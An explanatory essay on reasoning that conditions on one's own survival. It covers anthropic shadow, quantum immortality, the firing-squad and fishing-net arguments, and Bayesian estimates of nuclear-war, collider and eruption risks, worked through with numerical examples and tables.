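# Conditioning on one's own survival: anthropic shadow, quantum immortality and risk-taking

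## What does it mean to condition on one's own survival?

Survival-conditioned reasoning takes one's own survival as given. An agent that is still running can remember narrow escapes and find traces of disasters that killed others, but it will never find a record of its own destruction or observe that it has ceased to exist. Some writers apply this reasoning to the past and conclude that a survivor can infer nothing from its survival about how dangerous its history was, because it was bound to find itself alive. Others apply it to the future and conclude that an agent need not consider its own death when choosing what to do, because it will never experience that death.

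The conclusion about the past rests on the idea of an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. A telephone poll that asks people whether they own a telephone has a similar bias. Almost everyone it reaches will say "yes", however few people in the country own one, so the answers are poor evidence of how common telephones are. Working out whether one's own survival is similarly poor evidence requires some probability theory.

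### One device, three agents

The standard account of learning from evidence is Bayesian. A reasoner gives each hypothesis a prior probability, asks how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true (the likelihood), and arrives at a posterior probability proportional to the product of the two, as Brewer, Lewis and Goodman set out in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), an astrobiology paper about what humans can infer from their own existence. With only two hypotheses in play the sum is easiest in odds:

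posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. If a reasoner starts at even odds and the evidence is four times as probable on hypothesis A as on hypothesis B, the reasoner ends at odds of 4 to 1 for A, a probability of 4/5. If the evidence is equally probable on both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

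Now suppose a device is either safe, and never harms its user, or lethal, and kills its user with probability 1/2 at each use, independently of earlier uses. An agent initially considers the two equally likely. The agent is forced to make the first five uses and survives them all.

If the device is safe, surviving five uses was certain. If it is lethal, the probability of surviving all five was (1/2)^5, or 1/32. Survival therefore moves the odds of lethal to safe from 1:1 to 1:32, which makes the probability that the device is lethal 1/33, or about 3%. A lethal device has a 1/2 chance of killing on each use, so the risk of dying on the next use is 1/66, down from 1/4 before the first.

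The same result holds for a group of agents. Suppose 64 agents each receive a device, and half of the devices are safe and half are lethal. After five uses, all 32 owners of safe devices are alive, and so is, on average, one owner of a lethal device. About one in 33 survivors therefore has a device that may kill its owner at the next use.

An ordinary Bayesian reasons this way, but a different agent, the non-learner, does not count its survival as evidence, on the grounds that it could not have found itself dead. It uses the probability of finding itself alive given that it is alive to look. That probability is 1 under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is also 1. However many uses it survives, the non-learner still assigns a probability of 1/2 to the lethal hypothesis and 1/4 to dying on the next use.

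Both agents can be said to condition on survival, but they do it differently. The ordinary Bayesian does so in the textbook sense, starting with the probabilities it held before the first use and updating them on having survived. The non-learner treats survival as background information before it compares the hypotheses, and then applies its even odds to the survivors. But those odds were right for the devices handed out to all 64 agents, not for the ones the 33 survivors still hold.

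A further agent, the renormaliser, may have no quarrel with the ordinary Bayesian about the past. It accepts 1/33 and 1/66. Its peculiarity appears when it looks ahead to the sixth use, which has these possible results:

- The device is safe and the agent lives: 64/66.
- The device is lethal and the agent lives: 1/66.
- The device is lethal and the agent dies: 1/66.

The renormaliser strikes out the result in which it dies, reasoning that it will never experience that result, and scales up the probabilities of the other two until they add to 1. They become 64/65 and 1/65, so it acts as if the risk of death were 0. An ordinary Bayesian would hold the same probabilities after surviving a sixth use, but the renormaliser adopts them before that use, while it is still deciding whether to press the button.

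| Uses survived | Ordinary Bayesian: device is lethal | Ordinary Bayesian: next use kills | Non-learner: next use kills | Renormaliser: risk it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/17 | 1/34 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1/66 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 1/2050 | 1/4 | 0 |

How much these differences matter depends on the stakes. Suppose the agent is paid in advance for each further use and counts its own death as a loss twenty times as large as the payment. A use is then worth accepting when the risk is below 1/20. The ordinary Bayesian would have refused after three survivals, when the risk was 1/18, but it accepts after five, when its expected loss is 20/66, or about a third of a payment. The non-learner calculates an expected loss of five payments and wrongly refuses. The renormaliser accepts, which happens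 to be right here, but it would also have accepted a new device with a risk of 1/4, and it would accept one that it knew to be lethal.

So the two habits lead to errors in opposite directions. Refusing to learn from survival makes an agent more cautious than its evidence warrants, whatever the numbers. As long as the danger per use stays constant, survival is more probable if the danger is low than if it is high, so surviving should lower the agent's estimate of the danger. An agent that ignores its survival keeps an estimate that is too high. Leaving out one's own death makes an agent reckless, and an agent with both habits is still reckless despite its caution. It believes that the next use carries a risk of 1/4 and presses the button anyway, because it ignores the chance of dying, however large.

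The device therefore separates two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is what an agent may infer about past danger from having survived it. The second is whether an agent's own future death counts among the outcomes of its choice.

### Looking back

The anthropic shadow concerns the backward-looking question. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave this name to the catastrophes that no present observer could find in the record. Nobody will ever discover that an asteroid 100 kilometres across struck the Earth within the last million years, because such an impact would have left nobody to discover it. They argue that analysts who estimate the risk of such events from observed frequencies will systematically underestimate it. For events that would certainly have extinguished humanity, they conclude that "we should have no confidence in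 historically based probability estimates". In that limiting case they take the non-learner's position, applied to the history of the Earth instead of the device. For less deadly events, they propose a correction to the observed rate. Anyone who accepts their argument will worry more about natural hazards than the record alone would warrant, and cannot use it to justify taking chances.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that there is anything to correct. On the Bayesian account, what a reasoner should believe depends on the evidence it has, and it does not matter in itself that the reasoner could not easily have had different evidence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) similarly asks whether a reasoner should weigh the existence of life as evidence or condition on it from the beginning. Its argument depends on rejecting the view that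 life carries no evidential weight once observers are taken as given.

The matter is hard to settle partly because a survivor has more than one kind of evidence. An outsider can know that a particular agent survived five uses of a device, but only that agent can know "I am the one who survived". This is a self-locating belief, a belief about who, where or when one is, as distinct from what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) introduces the idea with John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket in search of the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and saw to his cart only once he believed that he himself was making it.

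Philosophers have proposed rules for assigning probabilities to beliefs of this sort, and two recur throughout the literature on survival. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), one should reason as if one were randomly drawn from the observers who actually exist in one's reference class, the group one counts oneself as a typical member of. In *Anthropic Bias*, Nick Bostrom (2002) argues for SSA with a dungeon of a hundred cells, each holding one prisoner. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red, so a prisoner who cannot see the outside of the cell should be 90% confident that it is blue. A later chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, extends the rule from persons to times with a man without lasting memory who spends two hours in one room and one hour in another. At every moment, he should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in the first room. The standing difficulty with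 SSA is how to define the reference class, because different definitions can give different answers.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that one should treat one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world and creates one person on tails and two on heads. Someone who wakes there without knowing the result, and who uses SSA alone, leaves the probability of tails at 1/2. Adding SIA lowers it to 1/3, because heads creates twice as many people. Bostrom rejects SIA because of what it implies on a cosmic scale. If two physical theories were otherwise equally likely and one implied a trillion times as many observers, a "presumptuous philosopher" using SIA could declare that theory about a trillion times more likely and tell physicists that they needn't test it. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge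 this problem but point out that SIA fits every statistical method based on likelihoods.

These rules bear on survival because deadlier histories leave fewer observers. A principle about how the number of observers should affect one's beliefs therefore indirectly affects what one should conclude from being alive. Thomas regards this as a reason to keep such principles separate from everyday judgements of chance, and thinks it would be unfortunate if we couldn't estimate a coin's bias without a theory of how many people the coin might have brought into existence.

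### Looking forward

In the device example, leaving one's own death out of the sum looks like a clear mistake. The best-known argument for leaving it out comes from one interpretation of quantum mechanics.

Quantum mechanics describes a system by a state that assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each possible result of a measurement. The Born rule turns amplitudes into probabilities by squaring their size, so an amplitude of 1/√2 gives a probability of 1/2. On the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every outcome of the measurement occurs, each on its own branch of reality. The experimenter has a successor on each branch who sees that branch's outcome and is unaware of the others. The squared amplitude of a branch is called its branch weight, and it plays the role that probability plays elsewhere. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett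 Multiverse*, argues that the many-worlds interpretation is the only way to understand current physics, and grants that this claim is controversial. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) reports its author's impression that many-worlds ideas now dominate in fields such as string theory and cosmology, but warns that the label covers many incompatible theories.

Suppose now that the device is certainly lethal and that a quantum measurement triggers it. On the many-worlds interpretation, both outcomes occur. After five uses, the agent is alive on one branch, with a weight of 1/32, and dead on other branches, with a combined weight of 31/32. This is the set-up of quantum suicide, a thought experiment in which a quantum event decides whether the subject dies at once. *Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP* (Baumann and Rolandi, 2026), an April Fools' paper that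 nonetheless gives the usual definitions, describes the subject as someone who always survives from their own point of view. Quantum immortality is the claim that such a subject should always expect to find themselves alive.

That is a claim about the future, and it involves the renormaliser's step, in which the subject ignores the branches without a living successor and treats the rest as if they carried all the weight. Concluding that she should press the button requires a further premise, that only what she will go on to experience matters to her choice. Someone could expect to find herself alive and still care about the branches on which her family buries her. A believer in quantum immortality also doesn't have to misjudge the device. She can be certain that it is lethal, and that after its next use she will be dead on branches carrying half of the present weight, and still expect to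 be alive.

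## Is having survived evidence that the danger was small?

The philosopher John Leslie used a story about a firing squad to show that survival can call for an explanation even though the survivor could not have observed anything else. Expert marksmen all fire at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner should suspect that they missed on purpose or that somebody loaded the rifles with blanks. Instead he says there is nothing to explain, since he would not be there to wonder about it if they had hit him. He treats his survival just as the non-learner treats five safe uses of its device, so a fault in his reasoning is also a fault in the non-learner's.

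### The prisoner and the fishing net

The prisoner's best defence comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who was attacking a different argument. Some theologians hold that the constants of physics suit life so well that they are evidence of a designer. Sober answered with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a load of fish, all longer than ten inches, using a net with holes ten inches wide. The net would bring up only large fish even if the lake held fish of all sizes, so the catch is no evidence about whether the lake also contains smaller ones.

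Sober's principle is that a reasoner must account for how an observation came about before comparing how probable each hypothesis makes it. Human observers could only ever have found constants that permit life, so for Sober their existence acts like the net. Similarly, a prisoner who is alive to look is certain to find that the shots missed, whether the marksmen meant to kill him or to spare him. A bystander could have seen him live or die, and so may conclude from his survival that they meant to spare him.

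Richard Swinburne, in whose version twelve marksmen fire twelve rounds each, thought the prisoner's remark absurd. He held that an improbable event remains improbable, and still needs explaining, even if nobody could have observed anything unless it had happened. Leslie's own principle is that a coincidence calls for an explanation when a tidy one is available, such as a plot among the marksmen.

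Swinburne and Leslie make the prisoner look foolish but don't quite identify his mistake, as Weisberg (2005) does in *Firing Squads and Fine-Tuning*. Weisberg argues that Sober's view would forbid plainly correct inferences in everyday cases, and that the trouble lies in a confusion about "what information an agent ought to treat as background". The prisoner knew before the volley that he was alive, so he may take that for granted. But whether he would be alive afterwards depended on what the marksmen intended, which is what he is trying to find out. If he treats his survival as background before comparing the hypotheses, he discards his best evidence about them.

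Some invented numbers show how much evidence the prisoner discards. Suppose that before the volley he puts the chance of a plot to spare him at one in a million. Suppose also that each of the twelve marksmen fires once, and that one who shoots to kill misses one time in ten, independently of the others. Without a plot, the probability that all twelve miss is one in a trillion. Survival therefore multiplies the odds of a plot by a trillion, which brings them to about a million to one in favour. Before the volley, he could have concluded that if he was still alive a minute later, the marksmen were almost certainly sparing him. Nobody would object to that judgement, and learning a minute later that he is alive gives him no good reason to abandon it.

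Sober's position is also awkward because it requires the prisoner and the bystander to disagree even after they have shared everything relevant they know about the marksmen. Sober later conceded that the prisoner may infer a plot, but he still rejected the argument from the constants of physics.

### Could not see otherwise, or could not happen otherwise

The prisoner is right that he could not have observed a hit, but he is wrong to treat the misses as if they had been certain. Given that he sees anything, the probability that he sees misses is 1 whether or not there is a plot. But the probability that he survives the volley is 1 if there is a plot and one in a trillion if there isn't.

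A patient knows that she is equally likely to get either of two surgeons, one who loses 1 patient in 100 and one who loses 90 in 100. If she wakes after the operation, the odds are 99 to 10 that she had the better surgeon, a probability of about 91%. This is true even though she could not have observed her own death under anaesthetic. A nurse who watched her wake should reach the same figure.

Eddington's net makes its result certain, or nearly so, since it brings up large fish from either lake. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) gives a similar case, in which a forest contains a pack of either five or ten wolves and someone has promised to show you a wolf either way. Seeing the wolf leaves the odds even. Burock argues that the value of evidence depends on what the set-up guaranteed and what it left open, and he treats "I observe" as a precondition of inquiry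 that cannot help us choose between theories of the universe. That may be right about universes, since there was never a time when we existed and our fate was still undecided. But it doesn't apply to the prisoner, who existed before the volley and had no guarantee of surviving it.

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same point about a survivor of Russian roulette, who may infer that he picked up the safer gun. It extends the point to the anthropic shadow, at least if there is only one world.

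### Counting the survivors

Counting agents is another way to check these arguments. If 1,000 agents go through the earlier trial of the five-use device, half of them with safe devices, about 516 survive. Of these, 16, or 3%, have lethal devices and are still in danger. Non-learners among the survivors would expect that number to be 258.

The count depends on the original mix of devices. If 990 of the 1,000 had been lethal, about 31 of their holders would have survived, along with the 10 holders of safe devices. A survivor's probability of holding a lethal device would then have fallen from 99% to about 76%. Survival is evidence that the danger is smaller than one thought, but the danger may still be large.

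It also matters that nobody added people to the group. Suppose an experimenter keeps recruiting until she has 500 survivors of each kind. About 16,000 people will have to use lethal devices, and half of the survivors will then be in danger. The non-learner's answer would be correct in this experiment because the experimenter fixed the number of survivors in advance, much as Burock's guide has promised a wolf. Even so, a recruit who knew the plan should have put the chance of a lethal device at 97% before using it, and surviving would have lowered that to 50%.

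A subtler assumption is that each survivor regards itself as equally likely to be any of the 516. That is hard to dispute when safe and lethal devices are mixed together, but suppose the maker tossed a coin and made all 1,000 devices safe or all 1,000 lethal. Even if all are lethal, about 31 agents will survive, so at least one survivor is practically certain. An agent that reasons from "somebody survived" therefore keeps its probability that the devices are lethal at 1/2, while one that reasons from "I survived" lowers it to 1/33.

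The rules for self-locating belief give different results. The self-indication assumption gives 1/33. The self-sampling assumption also gives 1/33 if the reference class contains all 1,000 agents who began the trial, but 1/2 if it contains only those now alive. The larger class seems better, since every agent in it existed before the danger and could have asked what its survival would show. With a single agent, or a single planet, the problem disappears, because "somebody survived" and "I survived" then mean the same thing.

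### Surviving the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union spent four decades ready to destroy each other with nuclear weapons, but never did. People usually conclude that deterrence worked. In *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, jefftk (2013) describes a common retort that survival can't show deterrence was any use, because a nuclear war would have left nobody to observe the other outcome. *We live in the luckiest timeline* extends the point to existential risks in general and concludes that survival gives "basically zero insight" into their probability.

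This is the non-learner's mistake again, and counting survivors has already shown why it is wrong. The remaining question is how strongly the years without nuclear war count as evidence that the danger was small. *Less Hollywood More Car Crash*, from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, collects four estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear war. The experts surveyed by Dennis and Armstrong put it at about 0.05%. Martin Hellman estimated between 0.02% and 0.5% for a war arising from a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Anthony Barrett and colleagues gave a range from 0.001% to 7% for a war between the United States and Russia. The highest central figure comes from Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2018), which considers wars that begin in a crisis, in an accident or false alarm, and in a conventional conflict. Lundgren concluded that the expected probability of nuclear war over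 66 years had been above 50%, or a little over 1% a year.

If the yearly probability is constant, the chance of getting through 62 years without a war is easy to work out:

| Yearly probability of nuclear war | Chance of 62 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.05% (expert survey) | 97% |
| 0.5% (top of Hellman's range) | 73% |
| 1% (about Lundgren's figure) | 54% |
| 7% (top of Barrett's range) | 1% |

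The quiet years are strong evidence against a 7% risk, because they are almost 90 times less likely at 7% than at 0.05%. They barely distinguish 0.05% from 1%, since the likelihood ratio is less than 2. Someone who started out thinking 1% plausible should still think so.

This partly explains the appeal of the non-learner's position. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight imagines a man who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months and then declares the hobby safe. Dynomight suggests that a critic who replies "If you'd died, you wouldn't be here" really means that there were strong reasons to think the hobby dangerous and that a few months are too short to outweigh them. If juggling has a 1% chance of killing him each weekend, he has an 89% chance of surviving twelve weekends, so surviving that long is only very weak evidence of safety. Dynomight likewise treats 62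 years without nuclear war as a reason to modestly lower one's estimate of the yearly risk.

Nuclear war is also a poor example of a danger that leaves no observers. As a participant in the online discussion *Nuclear war anthropics* points out, it would probably have left many people alive, and they would have known about it. Suppose that war was 90% likely on a pessimistic hypothesis and 10% likely on an optimistic one, and that half of humanity would have survived it. The absence of war then favours the optimistic hypothesis by 9 to 1. If we take our own survival as given, it still favours that hypothesis by about 5 to 1, because on the pessimistic hypothesis anyone alive today would probably have lived through a war.

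A more serious challenge comes from near misses, such as false alarms and confrontations at sea that might have ended in a launch. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes a podcast in which the host, Julia Galef, tells the philosopher Toby Ord that she would have given many of these incidents about a 25% chance of leading to war, but that escaping so many would be surprising, which makes her doubt her estimates. Ten independent incidents at 25% would leave a 6% chance of peace, and twenty would leave 0.3%. Ord agrees that figures like these suggest an error, and adds that little has been written on how to assign probabilities to past events whose outcome is known. *Nuclear war anthropics* asks why neither of them considers the possibility that the estimates were right and that only the lucky worlds still have people to question them.

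Galef's doubt is the better response. Ten incidents without a war are 16 times more probable if each had a 1% chance of escalating than if each had a 25% chance. Selection doesn't favor the higher figure, for the same reason it doesn't favor the non-learner. *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* cites industrial estimates of about 50 to 3,000 near misses per accident, typically in the hundreds. At one war per 300 near misses, twenty incidents would pass without a war 94% of the time. This comparison is loose, though, because industrial reports include many minor lapses, while the nuclear incidents became famous because they were serious. In *CMC at 60*, Hellman (2022) judges that the Cuban crisis alone had a greater than 10% chance of becoming a full-scale nuclear war, and that humanity would probably not survive ten crises like it.

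Near misses therefore have two effects on an estimate of the risk. Each additional one shows that dangerous situations arise more often than one had thought, and also that they escalate less often. A simple model combines the two. Start with no opinion about the chance that an incident escalates, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After *n* incidents without a war, the estimated chance for the next one is 1/(*n* + 2). If those incidents took place over 62 years, they arrive at a rate of *n*/62 a year, and the expected number of wars per year is

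(*n*/62) × 1/(*n* + 2)

For two incidents this comes to 0.8% a year, for ten to 1.3%, and for twenty to 1.5%. It never exceeds 1/62, or 1.6%, however many more incidents turn up in the archives. Learning about near misses should make a survivor more worried, but by much less than Galef's original 25% would suggest. The figures are probably too high, since the model's starting assumption is that an average incident is as likely as not to end in war.

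*Nuclear Fine-Tuning* objects that if there are many versions of Earth, a good share of them have already suffered a nuclear catastrophe, so our escape is little evidence of how stable the nuclear order is. The objection depends on the other Earths existing. As in the trial in which all 1,000 devices were alike, it also raises the question of whether to reason from "somebody survived" or from "we did".

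### The broken collider

In September 2008 the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, broke down shortly after it was first switched on. Scientific American's *Hobbled LHC shuttered for repairs; 'No big deal' say scientists* reported a large helium leak, probably due to a faulty electrical connection between two magnets, and a delay of at least two months. Some people had feared that the machine would create a black hole or destroy the Earth in some other way. People joked that it had to break down, because nobody would be left to notice if it worked.

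In *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked whether it would take 10, 20 or 50 failures before one should start to believe the joke. The roboticist Hans Moravec had raised the possibility twenty years earlier. Z. M. Davis, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, assumed that the prior odds against the collider being deadly were a billion to one, that survivors would be certain to see a deadly collider fail, and that a harmless one would fail one time in five. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the collider is deadly by 5, so after thirteen failures it is more likely to be deadly than not.

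Another commenter, simon, replied that failures should not raise the probability that the collider is deadly above its prior. A loose connection is as likely in a deadly collider as in a harmless one. Unless something links the machine's reliability to its deadliness, the likelihood ratio is 1.

The two calculations look equally respectable, and a count shows where they part. Take 1,000 worlds, each with a collider that breaks down one time in five, and let half of the colliders be deadly:

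| | Collider breaks down | Collider works |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly | 100 worlds survive | 400 worlds end |
| Harmless | 100 worlds survive | 400 worlds survive |

Simon is right that a breakdown leaves the odds unchanged, since half of the colliders in the 200 worlds with a broken collider are deadly, as at the start. The table also contains Davis's factor of 5. Only 100 of the 600 surviving worlds have a deadly collider, so the odds given survival alone are 1 to 5. Learning of a breakdown multiplies those odds by 5, which brings them back to even. Davis applied the factor of 5 to the original odds without first lowering them to allow for survival. This is how a non-learner, who doesn't count survival as evidence of safety, comes to treat an ordinary breakdown as evidence of danger.

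Yudkowsky defended the calculation in the comments by holding fixed the probability that the collider was deadly while presuming survival. When pressed to justify this, he said he was using self-sampling without self-indication, knew it was wrong, and had nothing better. He had also noticed that the collider broke before it was due to produce any collisions, so at first even a deadly one would have left everyone alive. The breakdown would begin to count as evidence only some weeks later, when collisions were overdue. Someone who reasoned this way could foresee becoming more afraid of the collider without expecting to learn anything new about it, which is a good sign that the reasoning is flawed.

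### Luck or a hidden protector

A hundred collider failures in a row would be evidence of something, but probably not that the collider was deadly and the world had been lucky. Another commenter, Alejandro, observed that a secret group of cranks sabotaging the machine was more probable to begin with than a machine that could destroy the Earth, so after many failures he would believe saboteurs were responsible.

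Suppose we assign a one-in-a-million chance to a hidden cause that stops the collider every time, while ordinary bad luck stops it one time in five. After nine failures, the hidden cause is about twice as likely as bad luck, and after thirteen it is more than 1,000 times as likely. By then, bad luck is equally implausible whether the collider is deadly or harmless. Alejandro's reply works even on Davis's assumptions. If survivors of a deadly collider are certain to see failures, so are people whose collider has saboteurs, so the failures can't distinguish between the two explanations. Saboteurs therefore remain a thousand times more likely than a deadly collider, as they were at the start of this example.

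Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Anthropic Shadow*, made a more demanding estimate than Davis's. In *If God hates the Higgs boson, we can build paradise on Earth*, a post for the Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute at Oxford, he calculated that 30 failed attempts in a row, all for unrelated reasons, would make it more likely than not that the collider was deadly. Requiring unrelated reasons rules out a shared fault such as a bad batch of magnets, but not a saboteur who varies the method. It also doesn't rule out a theory by the physicists Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya, discussed in the same post, in which a signal from the future prevents the production of Higgs particles. The collider would then fail for one apparently unrelated reason after another, even though no world had ended. Sandberg himself put the chance of anything stranger than ordinary hardware trouble at about two in a billion.

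A hidden protector could still be indirect evidence of danger if it knew whether the collider was deadly and stepped in only when the world was at stake. Cranks would sabotage a harmless collider as readily as a deadly one, so discovering them would reveal little about the physics. But even with an informed protector, the evidence of danger would come from the protector's knowledge, and a visitor from elsewhere who watched the failures could draw the same conclusion.

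Luck and a protector also lead to different expectations about the next attempt. If a run of failures was luck, the collider will probably work next time, and if it is deadly, everyone will die. If something is stopping it, it will probably stop again, and investigators can look for the cause. In 2008 they found a cause after a single breakdown. Physics Today's *Did design flaws doom the LHC?* (2010) reported that Lucio Rossi, who had overseen the production of the magnets, thought the accident was avoidable human error. The collider was then about to begin its first full scientific run, which it completed without causing a catastrophe.

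A reply in *Nuclear war anthropics* applies the same idea to the Cold War. Someone who survived through an unlikely event should expect it to have been the least unlikely one that would have saved them. Twenty independent escapes, each with a 75% chance, would be very unlikely. Survival would have taken much less luck if officers and leaders were more reluctant to launch than the stories suggest. That reluctance would be the hidden protector, but unlike the lethal device, it can change from one crisis to the next. Sixty years without a nuclear war are evidence about the people and procedures of those years, and tell us about the next crisis only to the extent that those people's successors are equally reluctant.

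## Why might a survivor's record understate the danger?

The superpowers have never fought a nuclear war, but asteroid impacts and giant eruptions have happened many times, and geologists can count the craters and ash layers. The obvious way to estimate how often such an event happens is to divide the number of past events by the length of the record. According to the anthropic shadow argument, that estimate will tend to be too low, because the planets with the worst histories have nobody on them to count the events. On the moderate version of this argument, which is weaker than that of the prisoner before the firing squad, survival can still be informative, but survivors' records contain fewer disasters than the true rate would lead one to expect.

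### The eruption model

The model behind the argument comes from a dispute about life on other planets. Supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis think that complex life is very uncommon, partly because the Earth's catastrophes seem well adjusted to it, mild enough to leave something alive yet violent enough to clear the way for new kinds of animals. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2007) replied in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* that observers on any planet will find that its past catastrophes were survivable, so we cannot infer from the Earth's past whether the Earth is typical.

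To illustrate this he takes one interval of past time in which a supervolcano may have erupted. Let *P* be the chance that it erupted and *Q* the chance that humanity survives such an eruption. If there was no eruption, the model assumes that humanity survived. Two kinds of history then end with people alive to study them:

- no eruption, with probability 1 − *P*
- an eruption that humanity survived, with probability *PQ*

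By Bayes's rule, the probability of a past eruption given that people exist is the second figure divided by the sum of the two:

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

This is smaller than *P* whenever eruptions are possible but not certain and *Q* is less than 1.

Ćirković's example, which he and colleagues reused in 2010, is an eruption like that of Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. One hypothesis, which Ćirković described as speculative, is that Toba reduced the human population to about 1,000. In the example, such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years (*P* = 0.5), and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it (*Q* = 0.1). Out of 1,000 planets like the Earth, 500 would have no eruption over a million years and would keep their observers. The other 500 would have one, and only 50 of those would keep their observers. Of the 550 planets that still had observers, 50 would have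 an eruption in their past, which is 1 in 11.

Dividing the true chance by this figure gives what Ćirković calls the overconfidence parameter:

*P* ÷ [*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)] = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

Here the factor is 0.5 divided by 1/11, or 5.5. The formula can also be written as *P* + (1 − *P*)/*Q*. When *P* is very small, the factor is close to 1/*Q*, its upper limit for a given *Q*. The factor is therefore largest for events that are both rare and deadly.

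| Chance of surviving an eruption (*Q*) | Past eruption, given survivors (*P* = 0.5) | Factor if *P* = 0.5 | Factor if *P* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1/11 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 1/101 | 50.5 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 1/1,001 | 500.5 | 990 |
| 0 | 0 | no limit | no limit |

Ćirković explains the result as a broken symmetry between past and future. A survivor who knows that the probability of an eruption in a million years (*P*) is 0.5 and the probability of surviving one (*Q*) is 0.1 should assign a probability of 1/11 to an eruption in the last million years and 1/2 to one in the next million. The volcano is equally likely to erupt in either period, but the survivor's existence is evidence only against a past eruption.

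Ćirković and colleagues also sketch a model with a series of possible disasters instead of a single interval, and the same effect appears on a larger scale. Suppose a million planets go through ten periods, each with the same *P* and *Q* as before. About 2,500 will still have observers at the end. An average planet with no extinction risk would have had five eruptions, but the survivors will find an average of 0.9. About 77% of them will find one eruption or none, while ten tosses of a fair coin would give one head or none only about 1% of the time. Even if the survivors' geologists date every layer of ash correctly, they may still have a very unusual sample.

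In the series model, survivors can also learn how deadly the disasters are from the number in their past. Suppose a survivor starts by treating every value of *Q* as equally likely. If they find no past disasters, they learn nothing about *Q*, and their estimated chance of surviving the next disaster stays at 1/2. If they find two, they have reason to think that such disasters are often survivable, and the estimate rises to 3/4.

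### Events that nobody survives

At the bottom of the table, *Q* is 0 and the record is empty whatever the value of *P*. Ćirković and colleagues say that historical estimates deserve no confidence at all in this case. Their main example is a vacuum phase transition, in which empty space would change to a different state and a bubble of the new state would spread outwards, destroying everything it reached. Some physicists have speculated that this could happen, and others have asked whether a particle collider might trigger it.

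In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees noted that the Earth and the Moon have survived about 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays striking them with far more energy than any collider could produce in the near future. They inferred that disasters triggered by such collisions must be so rare in nature that a collider would add no significant risk. In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008), Ćirković objects that observers everywhere will find no such disaster in their past, whether such disasters are common or rare. Ćirković and colleagues raise the same objection to the 2008 safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, which also appealed to the age of the solar system.

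This objection doesn't apply to part of Hut and Rees's argument, as Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge. Any conceivable collider will produce far fewer risky collisions than nature does. That comparison doesn't depend on anyone having survived, and it implies that a collider adds only a small fraction to the natural risk. But it can't show that the natural risk is tiny. If the natural rate were one disaster in 10^50 years, even a thousandfold increase would be harmless, but Hut and Rees inferred the low rate from the fact that the Earth and the Moon still exist.

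The claim about *Q* = 0 is also much stronger than the claim about Toba. One can conclude that the record is worthless only by taking survival for granted before comparing the possible rates, as the prisoner did with the marksmen. The 5.5 in the Toba example doesn't require this step. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, accepted the stronger claim and instead used the ages of planets to look for a limit on the risk.

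### Missing fish and missing stock exchanges

The argument is appealing largely because it resembles more familiar cases of biased sampling. Bostrom begins *Anthropic Bias* with Eddington's example of a fishing net that small fish slip through, and argues that the need for an observer can filter evidence just as an instrument like the net does. In this analogy, the geological record is the catch, and the catastrophes that leave no observers are the small fish missing from it.

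Survivorship bias, the error of treating survivors as typical of the group they came from, is a closer comparison for the 5.5. Bostrom describes an investor who reads that shares have done much better than bonds over long periods. Most of the data comes from the American and British stock exchanges, whose unbroken records go back more than a century. Elsewhere, wars, revolutions and currency collapses have wiped out whole exchanges. The American and British exchanges were among the luckiest, so their history probably makes shares look safer than they are. A planet with an unbroken record of life resembles those two exchanges. But economists can correct the financial figures by piecing together the surviving records of failed exchanges, and we have no records from planets whose inhabitants died out.

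Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) give an example in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. If humans could evolve only after 10 million years without an asteroid impact, every human observer would find such a gap in the record, however often asteroids usually struck. The gap alone could therefore mislead them about the impact rate.

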